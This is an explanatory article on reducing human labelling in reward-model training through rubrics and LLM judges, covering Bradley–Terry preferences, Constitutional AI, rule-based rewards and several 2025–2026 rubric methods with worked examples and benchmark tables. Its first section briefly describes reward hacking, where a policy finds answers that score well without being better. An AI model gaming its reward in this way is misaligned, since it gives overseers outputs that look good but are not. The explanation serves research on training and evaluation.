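# Cutting the human cost of reward models while keeping their judgments explained by rubrics

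## What reward models, human labels and rubrics are

A reward model scores responses to prompts, and developers use the scores to train another language model. They need one wherever no program can check an answer the way a unit test checks whether code runs, such as when judging whether an explanation is clear or advice is sensible. Usually, people have compared thousands of pairs of answers so that a neural network can learn to predict their choices. A newer approach replaces most of these comparisons with a rubric, a written set of criteria that a second language model applies to each answer. This could reduce the number of human labels needed and provide a readable reason for every score.

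### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a ten-year-old, in at most three sentences, why the sky is blue. The policy, which is the language model being trained, produces two answers. Answer A is "Sunlight is a mix of colours. Air bounces the blue part around far more than the red part, so blue light reaches your eyes from every side." Answer B is five sentences long. It names Rayleigh scattering, explains that molecules much smaller than a wavelength scatter short wavelengths most, and comments on why the sky is not violet. Neither answer contains an error.

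A human labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. The resulting preference pair records only the prompt, the two answers and that mark. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gathered such judgments from about 40 contractors on some 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. To speed up the work, they had each contractor rank between four and nine answers at once, which yields six pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so even if a model imitated one labeller perfectly, its judgments would often differ from another's.

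These pairs then go into a scoring model. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained it to output a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that derives a scale from paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

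If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that a labeller chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 about 88%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. Here the labeller chose A, so the penalty is 0.31; if the labeller had chosen B, it would be 1.31. Each update shifts the scores to reduce that penalty over the dataset. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the same formula to train simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of short video clips. They likened it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Because people make mistakes even when one option is clearly better, they also allowed for a 10% chance that a person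 answers at random, which would lower the 73% to 71%.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scheme saves labour at this stage, for which Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Christiano and colleagues point out that asking a person for every reward would be prohibitively expensive over thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward, they needed feedback on less than 1% of the interactions. However, the reward model only approximates human judgment, so the policy can find answers that score well without being better (reward hacking). Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy's word probabilities drift from those of the model it started as.

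### Why the score carries no reason

Answer A's score of 2.0 means nothing on its own, because adding 5 to every score would leave the gaps between scores, and so the predicted preferences, unchanged. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the training objective constrains only relative differences. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, choosing it so that answers written by their labellers had an average score of 0.

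A more serious gap is that the label doesn't record why an answer was preferred. Answer A may have won because it kept to the limit, used plain words, was short, or appeared first on the screen. The label is the same in each case, and training strengthens whatever mix of features best predicts the labels across the dataset. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that, in their own data at OpenAI, some annotators ranking answers to messages about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other regions. A reward model fitted to such rankings could reward the hotline number everywhere, and nobody could tell from a single score. Publishing the labels would help little because, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observe in *Constitutional AI*, nobody can feasibly summarise the combined effect of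 tens of thousands of them.

### Judges and written criteria

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates responses. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three ways to use one: it can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution already known to be good. GPT-4, then the strongest judge available to them, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Unlike a scalar reward model, it could also write an explanation.

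The same experiments also showed that model judges make clear errors. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. Two weaker judges preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list in 91% of 23 trials, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. Those models and percentages are long out of date, but Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, still lists position and length among the biases that anyone using a judge must guard against.

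A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. They separate rubrics by grain. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic one gives a separate score to each dimension of quality, and an atomic one reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition, so that the judge answers "whether" rather than "how much". Here is an atomic rubric for the question about the sky, with the verdicts a competent judge should reach:

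| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Has at most three sentences | yes | no |
| States that air scatters blue light more than red | yes | yes |
| Uses no technical term without explaining it | yes | no |

With equal weights, A earns 3 out of 3 and B earns 1 out of 3. The rule that combines the verdicts into one reward is called the aggregation, and simple addition is only one option. A developer who disagrees with the result can see where to object, and the table shows what B would have to change. However, B's remark about violet, a real merit, earns nothing because no criterion covers it.

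The sentence limit makes sense only for this prompt, so it belongs in a prompt-specific rubric. The ban on unexplained jargon could apply to thousands of prompts, so it suits a reusable rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat the two kinds of rubric as one object at different levels of detail. General principles give a distribution over criteria before anyone has seen the prompt, P(R). A prompt-specific rubric is a draw from, or a best guess at, the distribution given the prompt, P(R | x).

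### How written rules entered the reward

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, was an early and influential move from human comparisons to AI feedback. Bai and colleagues first had a model criticise and revise its own harmful answers using written principles, then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. Next, they gave a feedback model a conversation, two responses and one of 16 principles picked at random. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the feedback model assigned to the two responses became the label. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons without human labels of harm. But the researchers then trained an ordinary preference model on those comparisons, so the result was again a single score that didn't show how the principles had been applied.

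Mu and colleagues removed that last step in 2024. They broke OpenAI's safety policy into propositions such as "Response contains a short apology" or the presence of judgmental language, and had a grader model estimate the probability that each was true of a given answer. A weighted sum of those probabilities went straight into reinforcement learning:

total reward = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

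Here r is the score from a conventional reward model trained on helpfulness, each φ is a feature computed from the grader's answers, and the weights w are fitted to synthetic examples. When the policy on refusals changes, staff can edit a proposition and refit the weights instead of sending thousands of answers back for relabelling. The method scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety with not refusing harmless requests, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety feedback.

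Rubric rewards spread widely in 2025 and 2026. Training against programmatic checks had brought large gains in mathematics and coding, and developers wanted something similar for open-ended tasks. *Rubrics as Rewards*, which Wolfe describes in detail, applied prompt-specific checklists to medicine and science, and HealthBench, a medical benchmark, made physician-written criteria familiar. Of the 19 methods in Shan and Shao's main table, 15 have 2026 citations. These methods don't provide the certainty of a unit test. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

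### Four kinds of human work

In these systems, people compare answers, write criteria, write reference answers, and check the judge, so "fewer human labels" can mean less of any of these four kinds of work.

Rubrics are supposed to replace the work of comparing answers, and the price of that work varies widely. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare a pair of video clips. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,070 judgments from practising lawyers, half comparisons and half rubric scores, and valued the lawyers' time at roughly $48,500, or $16 a judgment.

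Writing criteria can take little work or a great deal. Bai and colleagues used only 16 principles for all their prompts, and say they chose them in an ad hoc manner. A reinforcement learning experiment in *Autorubric* used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, or about 3,000 criteria for a small dataset.

Reference answers are easy to overlook when counting human work, since a method may generate every criterion automatically and still depend on an expert who has already solved the task. *Rubrics as Rewards* depends on reference answers in this way, and Wolfe reports that its results got noticeably worse without them. Reference answers also help a judge directly. On a small set of math problems, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

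Checking an automated judge requires audit labels, which are human labels used to measure or correct the judge rather than to train a model. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand, proposition by proposition, and tuned the grader's instructions against them. Using the same labels, they found that the smallest grader they tried was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%, a difference they could not have learned from the rubric alone. A good result for one judge also does not show that another is accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the studies that established LLM judging do not show that smaller, locally run models judge equally well, and that human preferences remain an important reference for validating them.

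A method can reduce one of these jobs while increasing another. Constitutional AI eliminated human comparisons for harmlessness from training, but its preference model still learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the team collected over 18,000 more to test the finished models. Rule-based rewards need few labels, but people must first settle a detailed policy and then write and test the propositions. Readers can't judge a claim that a method uses 90% fewer labels without knowing which labels were cut and what people did instead.

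Whether such trades are worth making depends partly on whether the written reasons are informative and true. A criterion like "the answer is helpful" can appear beside every score without explaining any of them. Even a precise criterion may play no part in the verdict. Human raters show a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences their marks on each item, and a judge that already favours answer A might similarly score each criterion to match.

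The other is the information lost when people label less. Yang and colleagues had lawyers assess the same legal work products by comparison and with an expert-written rubric. The researchers had used prompts to create three levels of quality. The mean rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores, and the comparisons took less than half the time. Creating the quality levels through prompts may favour overall impressions, and other rubrics might have done better. Still, these were experienced lawyers using criteria that other lawyers had written and reviewed, and their rubric scores missed most of the differences in quality that their comparisons detected.

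## How verdicts on single criteria become a reward

A rubric score can miss differences in quality because the judge's verdicts are wrong or because the criteria leave something out. The formula that combines the verdicts into a single number, used as the reward in reinforcement learning, can also hide these differences.

### Adding up the verdicts

The judge receives the prompt, one response and the rubric. For each criterion k it returns a verdict s_k, usually 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each criterion also has a weight w_k, and a common aggregation rule divides the points earned by the points available:

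R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

The division keeps R between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 20 criteria doesn't produce larger rewards than a prompt with seven. A unit test is a special case with one criterion, which a program can check.

For example, two responses might answer a question about which scan best detects a stone in the ureter, the tube between the kidney and bladder. Response P names the right scan but rambles and explains nothing. Response Q is short and mentions what CT can detect, but it wrongly calls ultrasound the most sensitive scan.

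| Criterion | Weight | Response P | Response Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan | 5 | yes | no |
| Explains that CT detects stones of varying sizes and compositions | 3 | no | yes |
| Is concise | 2 | no | yes |

P earns 5 out of 10 points and Q earns 3 + 2, so both get a reward of 0.5. Only the verdicts on single criteria show that one answer is right and the other wrong.

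Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If a group consists of P, Q, a perfect response and one that fails every criterion, the mean is 0.5 and both P and Q have an advantage of 0, so the policy learns nothing about which of them got the scan right. Raising the first weight to 6 would break this tie, but any fixed set of weights determines in advance how many small merits make up for a large fault.

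If the developer stores the verdicts along with the reward, they can see which criterion drove a rise in average reward, or rescore old responses under new weights without calling the judge again. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the verdicts to choose preference pairs for training models that take images and text. The better response in a pair must earn full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one half credit. The worse one must fail an essential criterion or get half credit on at least two. Their totals must also differ by a set margin. P would qualify as the better answer and Q as the worse, but they would not form a pair because their totals are equal.

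### Asking for one rating instead

Implicit aggregation leaves the weighing to the judge, which reads the whole rubric and returns one score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with the weighted sum. Its prompt tells the judge to consider all the criteria "holistically" and return an integer from 1 to 10, which is then rescaled to between 0 and 1. Such a judge might give P a 6 and Q a 2, which a fixed formula with the weights above cannot do. It also needs only one call per response, so scoring 16 responses on 7.5 criteria takes 16 calls instead of the 120 needed when every criterion gets its own call.

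However, the rating comes without verdicts on individual criteria, so a developer knows which criteria the judge was given, but not which ones the response failed or how much each one counted. Asking the judge to list verdicts next to its rating would help only if the rating followed from them, and the format doesn't guarantee that.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question, using its reference answer. The rubrics had 7 to 20 criteria, with an average of 7.5. Each criterion had a label, which the team converted into a number for the weighted sum: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.8 for avoiding a "pitfall". An essential criterion counts as much as an important one and an optional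 one together, which reproduces the tie between P and Q.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the trained models on HealthBench-1k, a 1,000-prompt subset of HealthBench, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The rows with prompt-specific criteria use rubrics written by GPT-4o:

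| Reward used in training | HealthBench-1k | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.0818 | 0.303 |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 0.2489 | 0.341 |
| Rating against the reference answer | 0.3155 | 0.378 |
| Generic criteria, weighted sum | 0.2472 | 0.349 |
| Prompt-specific criteria, weighted sum | 0.2979 | 0.303 |
| Prompt-specific criteria, one rating | 0.3194 | 0.366 |

The paper's headline gain of 28% is the increase from 0.2489 with the plain rating to 0.3194. But a judge given the reference answer and no rubric reached 0.3155, so most of that gain seems to come from the reference answer. The science results are hard to interpret because the standard deviations over four runs range from about 0.01 to 0.05.

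Rubrics helped more when Gunjal and colleagues trained on some of HealthBench's own prompts. Generated rubrics reached 0.359, rubrics written by people 0.348, and the rating against a reference 0.317. Rubrics generated without reference answers reached only 0.320. They describe even this weakest version as significantly better than the reference rating, though the gap is only 0.003.

In the medical experiment, the rule that leaves no record of verdicts beat the one that does. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the weights, since a judge can rebalance the criteria for each prompt, unlike a fixed scheme. Another of their experiments suggests that this explains only part of the difference. When they deleted the weights from the rubrics given to the holistic judge, the trained model scored 0.3756, compared with 0.3723 with the weights included, so the judge apparently made little use of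 them.

A holistic judge also sees the whole answer, so it can mark Q down heavily for naming the wrong scan, or penalise dangerous advice that no criterion mentions. Using o3-mini's rubrics instead of GPT-4o's lowered the HealthBench-1k score by 0.042 with the weighted sum but by only 0.009 with the single rating. The judge may have made up for the weaker rubrics with its own opinion, which would explain the smaller drop. If so, part of the single rating's better result came from judgments that the rubric doesn't document.

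The wording of the rubrics may also help explain why the explicit sum did worse. The published prompt for writing rubrics asks for pitfalls that begin with phrases such as "Does not mention", but the weighted sum assumes that a "yes" is good, so it could award points for a fault. A judge reading the same sentence can work out what the writer meant. The experiments don't separate these explanations, so they don't show that explicit sums are worse in general.

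The same study found that rubrics made judges from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters more accurate, and the smallest gained most. This makes sense, because a judge doesn't need to know which scan is right if a criterion names it. To measure accuracy, the team took health answers that clinicians had approved, had o3 write a worse version of each, and checked how often judges rated the original higher. This test also suits checklists, since o3 often made answers worse by removing or altering specific facts.

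Rubrics helped less consistently when the judge's scores were used as a training signal. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, using a rubric instead of a plain rating raised the trained policy's score from 0.220 to 0.267. The gain was smaller with larger judges, from 0.249 to 0.250 at 14 billion parameters and from 0.254 to 0.262 at 32 billion.

### Rubric Response Theory

Developers can also change how much each verdict counts. AutoRubric-T2I, for example, learns its weights from human comparisons. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, abandoned the sum altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats a response like a pupil sitting a test and each criterion like a question. Item response theory, which comes from educational measurement, estimates a pupil's ability from which questions the pupil got right, because some questions reveal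 more than others. Here each response has one hidden number, its quality z, and each criterion has two parameters:

P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing the criterion. The discrimination a sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. A response one unit above the difficulty passes 84% of the time if a is 1, and 99.9% of the time if a is 3. When a is close to zero, good and bad responses pass at nearly the same rate, so the verdict is weak evidence of a response's quality.

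The reward is the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, given a prior that quality is normally distributed around zero. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, so the method can handle new rubrics. During training, the network keeps adjusting to new verdicts as the policy improves.

Suppose all three criteria for the scan question have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and the prior has a variance of 1. Solving for z gives −0.28 for P and 0.28 for Q, because Q passed two criteria and P only one. If the first criterion has a discrimination of 3 instead, P scores higher, at 0.10 against −0.10 for Q. Neither calculation uses the weights 5, 3 and 2, so a safety requirement with a high weight will count heavily only if passing it correlates with passing the other criteria.

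Equal totals are a smaller problem in practice than the example suggests. In groups of eight responses, Yazdani and colleagues found that 5.8% of pairs tied under rubric points on their medical data and 20.6% on their science data. Their method reduced this to 3.6% and 19.1%. Since it almost always separates different patterns of verdicts, nearly all the remaining ties must be between responses with identical verdicts. No aggregation rule can tell these apart, so separating them would require better criteria.

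The team trained Qwen3.5-4B with GPT-5.5 as the judge and measured the percentage of criteria that responses met. Averaged over four datasets, Rubric Response Theory scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO with a weighted sum and 0.8 points higher than POW3R, which rescales the rubric's weights according to how much the verdicts vary within a group. The largest gains were on criteria that the base model often failed. When the team sorted the medical and science criteria into eight difficulty bands, the method gained 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of them, including every medium, hard and very hard band.

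These gains may not carry over to other models. The average fell by 0.2 points on Qwen3.5-2B and rose by 0.1 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each condition had only one training run, so random variation in training could explain some of the differences. Gains on two benchmarks outside the training data were 0.1 to 0.7 points. The main comparison also covers only rules that add up verdicts, so it doesn't show how the method would compare with a single holistic rating.

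The stronger practical argument for the method is that it requires less judging. A verdict adds the most information when it could go either way, and little when the model can already predict it. If two criteria discriminate equally well, one that a response has a 98% chance of passing carries less than a fifth of the information of one with a 50% chance. The method therefore judges a criterion, updates its estimate of each response's quality, and then picks the unjudged criterion that should be most informative for the whole group of responses. With half the criteria judged this way, the trained model stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full judging. The weighted sum lost 2.3 points when half the criteria were chosen at random. On the medical and science data, the selection cut judge requests by 49% and shortened each training step by roughly a quarter.

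Skipping criteria to save on judging leaves their verdicts out of the record. Even when every criterion is judged, a change in reward is harder to explain than it would be if the reward were a sum, because the effect of each verdict depends on the others. The model also assumes that every criterion reflects one shared quality. A rubric with criteria for both brevity and thorough coverage breaks that assumption, because responses that do better on one will often do worse on the other. Yazdani and colleagues suggest modelling several qualities in such cases.

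### Trained judges and repeated verdicts

The judges so far were general-purpose models following a prompt, and a suitable rubric in the prompt can improve them without any training. When Yu and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter open model criteria written for each image and question, its average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 71.7% to 74.8%, about level with GPT-5.4 at 74.9%. The open model's accuracy fell slightly on one of the five.

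Developers can also train a model specifically to follow rubrics. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) built judges that accept any rubric in plain language and return an explanation with a score, which can be a mark from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses, or true or false. They sampled 20,000 examples from 45 existing datasets and had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write out its evaluation of each. They kept the examples where its score matched the existing label, about 14,000 in total. A smaller set of 4,000 also left out examples that an untrained 4-billion-parameter model got right in all five attempts. Training needed few examples, but each depended on a label that somebody had already paid for or derived.

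On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two responses, training raised Qwen3-4B from 74.0% to 80.6%. Qwen3-14B started out stronger and gained less, rising from 81.5% to 84.0%. The proprietary model o4-mini scored 86.2% without this training. Qwen3-14B improved only in mathematics and code, while its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 73.4% on chat and from 91.0% to 89.5% on safety. All three Qwen3 judges also got worse at checking whether summaries were faithful to their source, with the smallest dropping from 75.9% to 66.7%. These results give little reason to train a judge this way for open-ended conversation.

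R3's explanations also record its judgments less precisely than a list of verdicts would. When Anugraha and colleagues trained a judge without the short explanations, RM-Bench accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.1%, and they kept the explanations for readability. A developer who wants a verdict on each criterion could run the judge in its true-or-false format once per criterion and add up the results, though this would take more calls.

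Any of these judges may answer differently when asked twice. Yu and colleagues scored each response three times and took the median for each criterion before computing the weighted sum. If the three verdicts are 1, 0 and 1, the median is 1. Suppose a judge makes a random error in 10% of yes-or-no verdicts. The median is wrong only when at least two of the three runs err, which happens 2.8% of the time. The procedure triples the number of calls, but it still leaves a separate verdict for each criterion, and disagreement between runs can indicate that a criterion is vague.

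However, the calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a judge misreads a criterion the same way each time, all three runs will be wrong, and so will their median. With a strong judge, such repeated errors may be most of the errors that remain. When Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts for each criterion and response, single verdicts differed from the consensus only 1.27% of the time, so voting could have corrected very few of them.

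## Learning one reusable rubric from a few labelled comparisons

A language model can write a rubric's criteria from preference labels, so people don't have to. A label doesn't record the labeller's reason, but the model can compare the two answers, guess the reason and write it down as a criterion. If the same reasons recur across prompts, a small sample of pairs should reveal most of them. *Auto-Rubric* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the similarly named *Autorubric*, bases its method on this assumption. In the February 2026 version, the method uses 70 pairs to produce one rubric that a judge can apply to any prompt.

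### From one comparison to a tested criterion

The method starts with a single preference pair. Qwen3-32B, an open model that handles every step of building the rubric, reads the prompt, both answers and the label, and proposes criteria that would explain the label. It then uses those criteria to judge the two answers without seeing the label. If its choice doesn't match the label, it receives the failed criteria and feedback on the error, then writes new criteria, for up to ten rounds.

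Suppose the labeller preferred the short answer about the blue sky to the long one that named Rayleigh scattering. The first proposed criterion might be "Explains the topic accurately and thoroughly". A judge following it would probably choose the long answer, so the criterion fails. A revised criterion, "Keeps to the requested length and uses words the reader knows", leads the judge to choose the short answer, so it passes.

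Xie and colleagues drew their pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons labelled by people. The proposed criteria led to the human choice for 86.1% of pairs before revision and 95.8% after. On UltraFeedback, where the labels come from GPT-4's scores, the rate rose from 93.9% to 99.2%. The model had seen each pair's label when it wrote the criteria, so these figures only measure how well the criteria fit a known label. A criterion can pass even if the labeller had a different reason for the choice. If a label is wrong, revision pushes the model towards a criterion that justifies the mistake.

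### Choosing criteria that differ from one another

The criteria from all the pairs go into a pool, which contains many rewordings of the same idea. To thin it out, the method turns each criterion into an embedding, a vector whose direction reflects the meaning of the text, and looks for a small set of criteria that point in different directions. It measures this with the coding rate:

C(R) = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|) )

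R is the set of selected criteria, |R| is their number, and the columns of the matrix E are their embeddings. EᵀE contains the similarity between each pair of criteria. I is the identity matrix, and ε controls how finely the formula distinguishes between criteria. The determinant, det, grows with the volume the embeddings span, so it is large when they point in different directions and small when they nearly coincide.

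For example, with vectors of length 1 and ε² = 0.5, two unrelated criteria, whose vectors are at right angles, have a coding rate of 0.69. Adding a third unrelated criterion raises it to 0.77. If the third instead rewords the first and has the same vector, the rate falls to 0.68, because |R| in the denominator has grown while the set covers nothing new.

Checking every subset would take too long, so the algorithm repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises the rate most. Xie and colleagues processed the pairs in batches of ten. The gain turned negative at the sixth batch. The process stopped after the seventh, at 70 pairs, because their stopping rule requires two poor batches in a row.

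They conclude that human preferences follow a small set of principles and that the remaining data would add no new ones. The stopping rule is weak evidence for this because it is triggered when new criteria start to resemble old ones, not when the rubric stops getting better at predicting labels. A different ε would also move the stopping point.

Finally, Qwen3-32B arranges the selected criteria under five headings, each with four concrete checks. The three-sentence limit in the sky question would fall under a general check on format, length and number of items. Xie and colleagues evaluate each heading with three measures. Coverage is the share of test pairs on which the heading, used alone, favours one answer rather than producing a tie. Precision is how often that choice matches the label. Contribution is how many percentage points of accuracy the full rubric loses when the heading is removed.

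| Heading | Contribution | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-structured presentation | 7.09 | 97.92 | 65.07 |
| Complete and coherent treatment of the prompt | 4.78 | 97.16 | 65.92 |
| Accurate facts that fit the context | 4.42 | 91.91 | 62.78 |
| Compliance with the user's instructions | 3.72 | 85.90 | 59.16 |
| Faithfulness to the story, tone and setting | 3.68 | 71.91 | 68.24 |

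No heading predicts quality well by itself, since guessing would give a precision of 50%. A heading's contribution measures how much the rubric depends on it, which can be more than the heading would add to an unaided judge. Removing the heading on clarity lowers performance by 7.09 points, but the entire rubric adds only 6.72 points to Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks used to test the method. If the two tests are comparable, a judge with the other four headings would do slightly worse than a judge with no rubric. That could happen if a list that omits clarity leads the judge to neglect something it would otherwise have considered.

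The judge reads all five headings together and returns a ranking with a written reason. As with the single rating in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a developer can read the criteria but does not get a separate verdict or weight for each one.

### How much the rubric improves a judge

Xie and colleagues tested the rubric on four benchmarks that check whether a judge or reward model picks the better response. The table shows results for the small model Qwen3-8B under different instructions, and then for two trained reward models. Arena-Hard is a benchmark with its own general judging prompt, and Inverse Constitutional AI is an earlier method that compresses preference data into principles.

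| Judge or reward model | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 74.37 | 81.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, five labelled examples in the prompt | 72.57 | 79.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard judging prompt | 78.93 | 82.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.73 | 84.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, Auto-Rubric | 80.91 | 84.60 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.20 | 81.98 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 86.50 | 90.93 |

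The rubric raises the average by 2.76 points, while showing the judge five labelled examples lowers it by 2.52. The gain is also not due to a lucky choice of pairs, since over five complete runs with different pairs, the standard deviation on RewardBench 2 was 0.38 points for Qwen3-8B, far below the gain of about 6.4.

Auto-Rubric leads Inverse Constitutional AI by only 0.15 points, which is within the variation between runs. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, it leads by 2.72 points, mostly because of one benchmark, and with Qwen3-14B it trails by 0.98 points. The rubric helps most judges, but it lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on RM-Bench from 87.70% to 83.15%.

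The comparison with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is less favourable to Auto-Rubric than it looks, because the two papers average their scores differently. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 78.20, the plain average of six RewardBench 2 subsets. Auto-Rubric's overall scores use some other average. It reports 82.27 for Qwen3-32B, but the six subset scores average 79.39. If the 8-billion-parameter judge's score is inflated by a similar 2.88 points, its 2.71-point lead over Skywork disappears.

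Voting makes the comparison with trained reward models more uneven. The judge took a majority vote over ten answers on RewardBench 2 and over five on two other benchmarks, and it answered once on RM-Bench. The prompted baselines used the same number of votes, so voting can't explain the gain over Qwen3-8B without a rubric. In a separate test with 1 to 30 votes, the rubric's advantage stayed at 6 to 7 points. But a trained reward model reads each answer once, whereas the prompted judge writes out its reasoning on every vote, so even five votes take far more compute. The strongest trained model in the table is also much more accurate than the prompted judge.

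The ablations, which remove or replace one step at a time, used Qwen3-32B as the judge:

| Version of the method | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.55 | 85.67 |
| Criteria proposed once and never revised | 79.84 | 86.07 |
| Criteria revised without checking them against the label | 81.98 | 85.79 |
| Criteria selected at random | 79.11 | 86.80 |
| Flat list instead of headings | 81.14 | 87.41 |
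| Full method | 82.27 | 88.11 |

On RewardBench 2, unrevised first proposals provide almost two thirds of the gain. Checking revisions against the label adds 0.29 points there, less than the standard deviation between runs, but it adds 2.32 points on RM-Bench. Selecting diverse criteria helps on both benchmarks.

With the rubric, Qwen3-32B's scores on RewardBench 2 rose by 25.49 points on the Ties subset, 10.34 on safety and 8.84 on factual accuracy, but by only 0.55 on mathematics. The rubric's advice to verify claims and follow instructions seems to help most where a judge might otherwise overlook these checks, and least where the judge must work out the answer.

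Xie and colleagues also used the judge to produce training data. They had it label pairs of answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly on those preferences. The resulting policy had a 54.2% win rate on Arena-Hard, compared with 55.1% for one trained on preferences from a Skywork reward model. After a correction for style, the rates were 57.0% and 50.3%, which suggests that the policy trained with the rubric relied less on length and formatting. But they took the comparison figures from another paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

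### The human supervision already in the judge

Skywork-Reward-V2 learned from 26 million preference pairs. Dividing that by 70 gives a data reduction of about 370,000-fold, but the two numbers count different things.

Liu and colleagues built the 26 million pairs from public preference data, which they curated in two stages with limited human labelling. In the first stage, people checked a relatively small set under a strict protocol, and language models labelled similar pairs using the human decisions as examples. This produced about one million pairs. The second stage supplied the rest without new human annotation. Many of the pairs were also unnecessary. With an earlier 16-million-pair version of the dataset, training on 1.8% of the data, or roughly 290,000 pairs, was enough to beat the previous best open reward model.

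The 70 pairs only adjust a judge that already works. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B averages 81.84 on the four benchmarks, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 81.98. By the reasoning behind the 370,000-fold claim, zero pairs could therefore replace 26 million. Qwen3-8B had acquired most of the necessary judgment before anyone labelled a pair for the rubric. It learned from human writing, and Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as standard in the later training of language models. The count of 70 excludes all of that human work.

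Scores depend heavily on which model applies the rubric. When Xie and colleagues gave the same HelpSteer3 rubric to Llama-3.1-8B, its score on RewardBench 2 rose from 43.80 to 45.36. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, scored 80.91 with that rubric. The 70 pairs can't account for this difference of more than 35 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the short rubric is also far from replacing a large dataset. The model averages 61.8 over all four benchmarks with the rubric, while the reward model that Liu and colleagues trained from it on their 26 million pairs averages 88.3.

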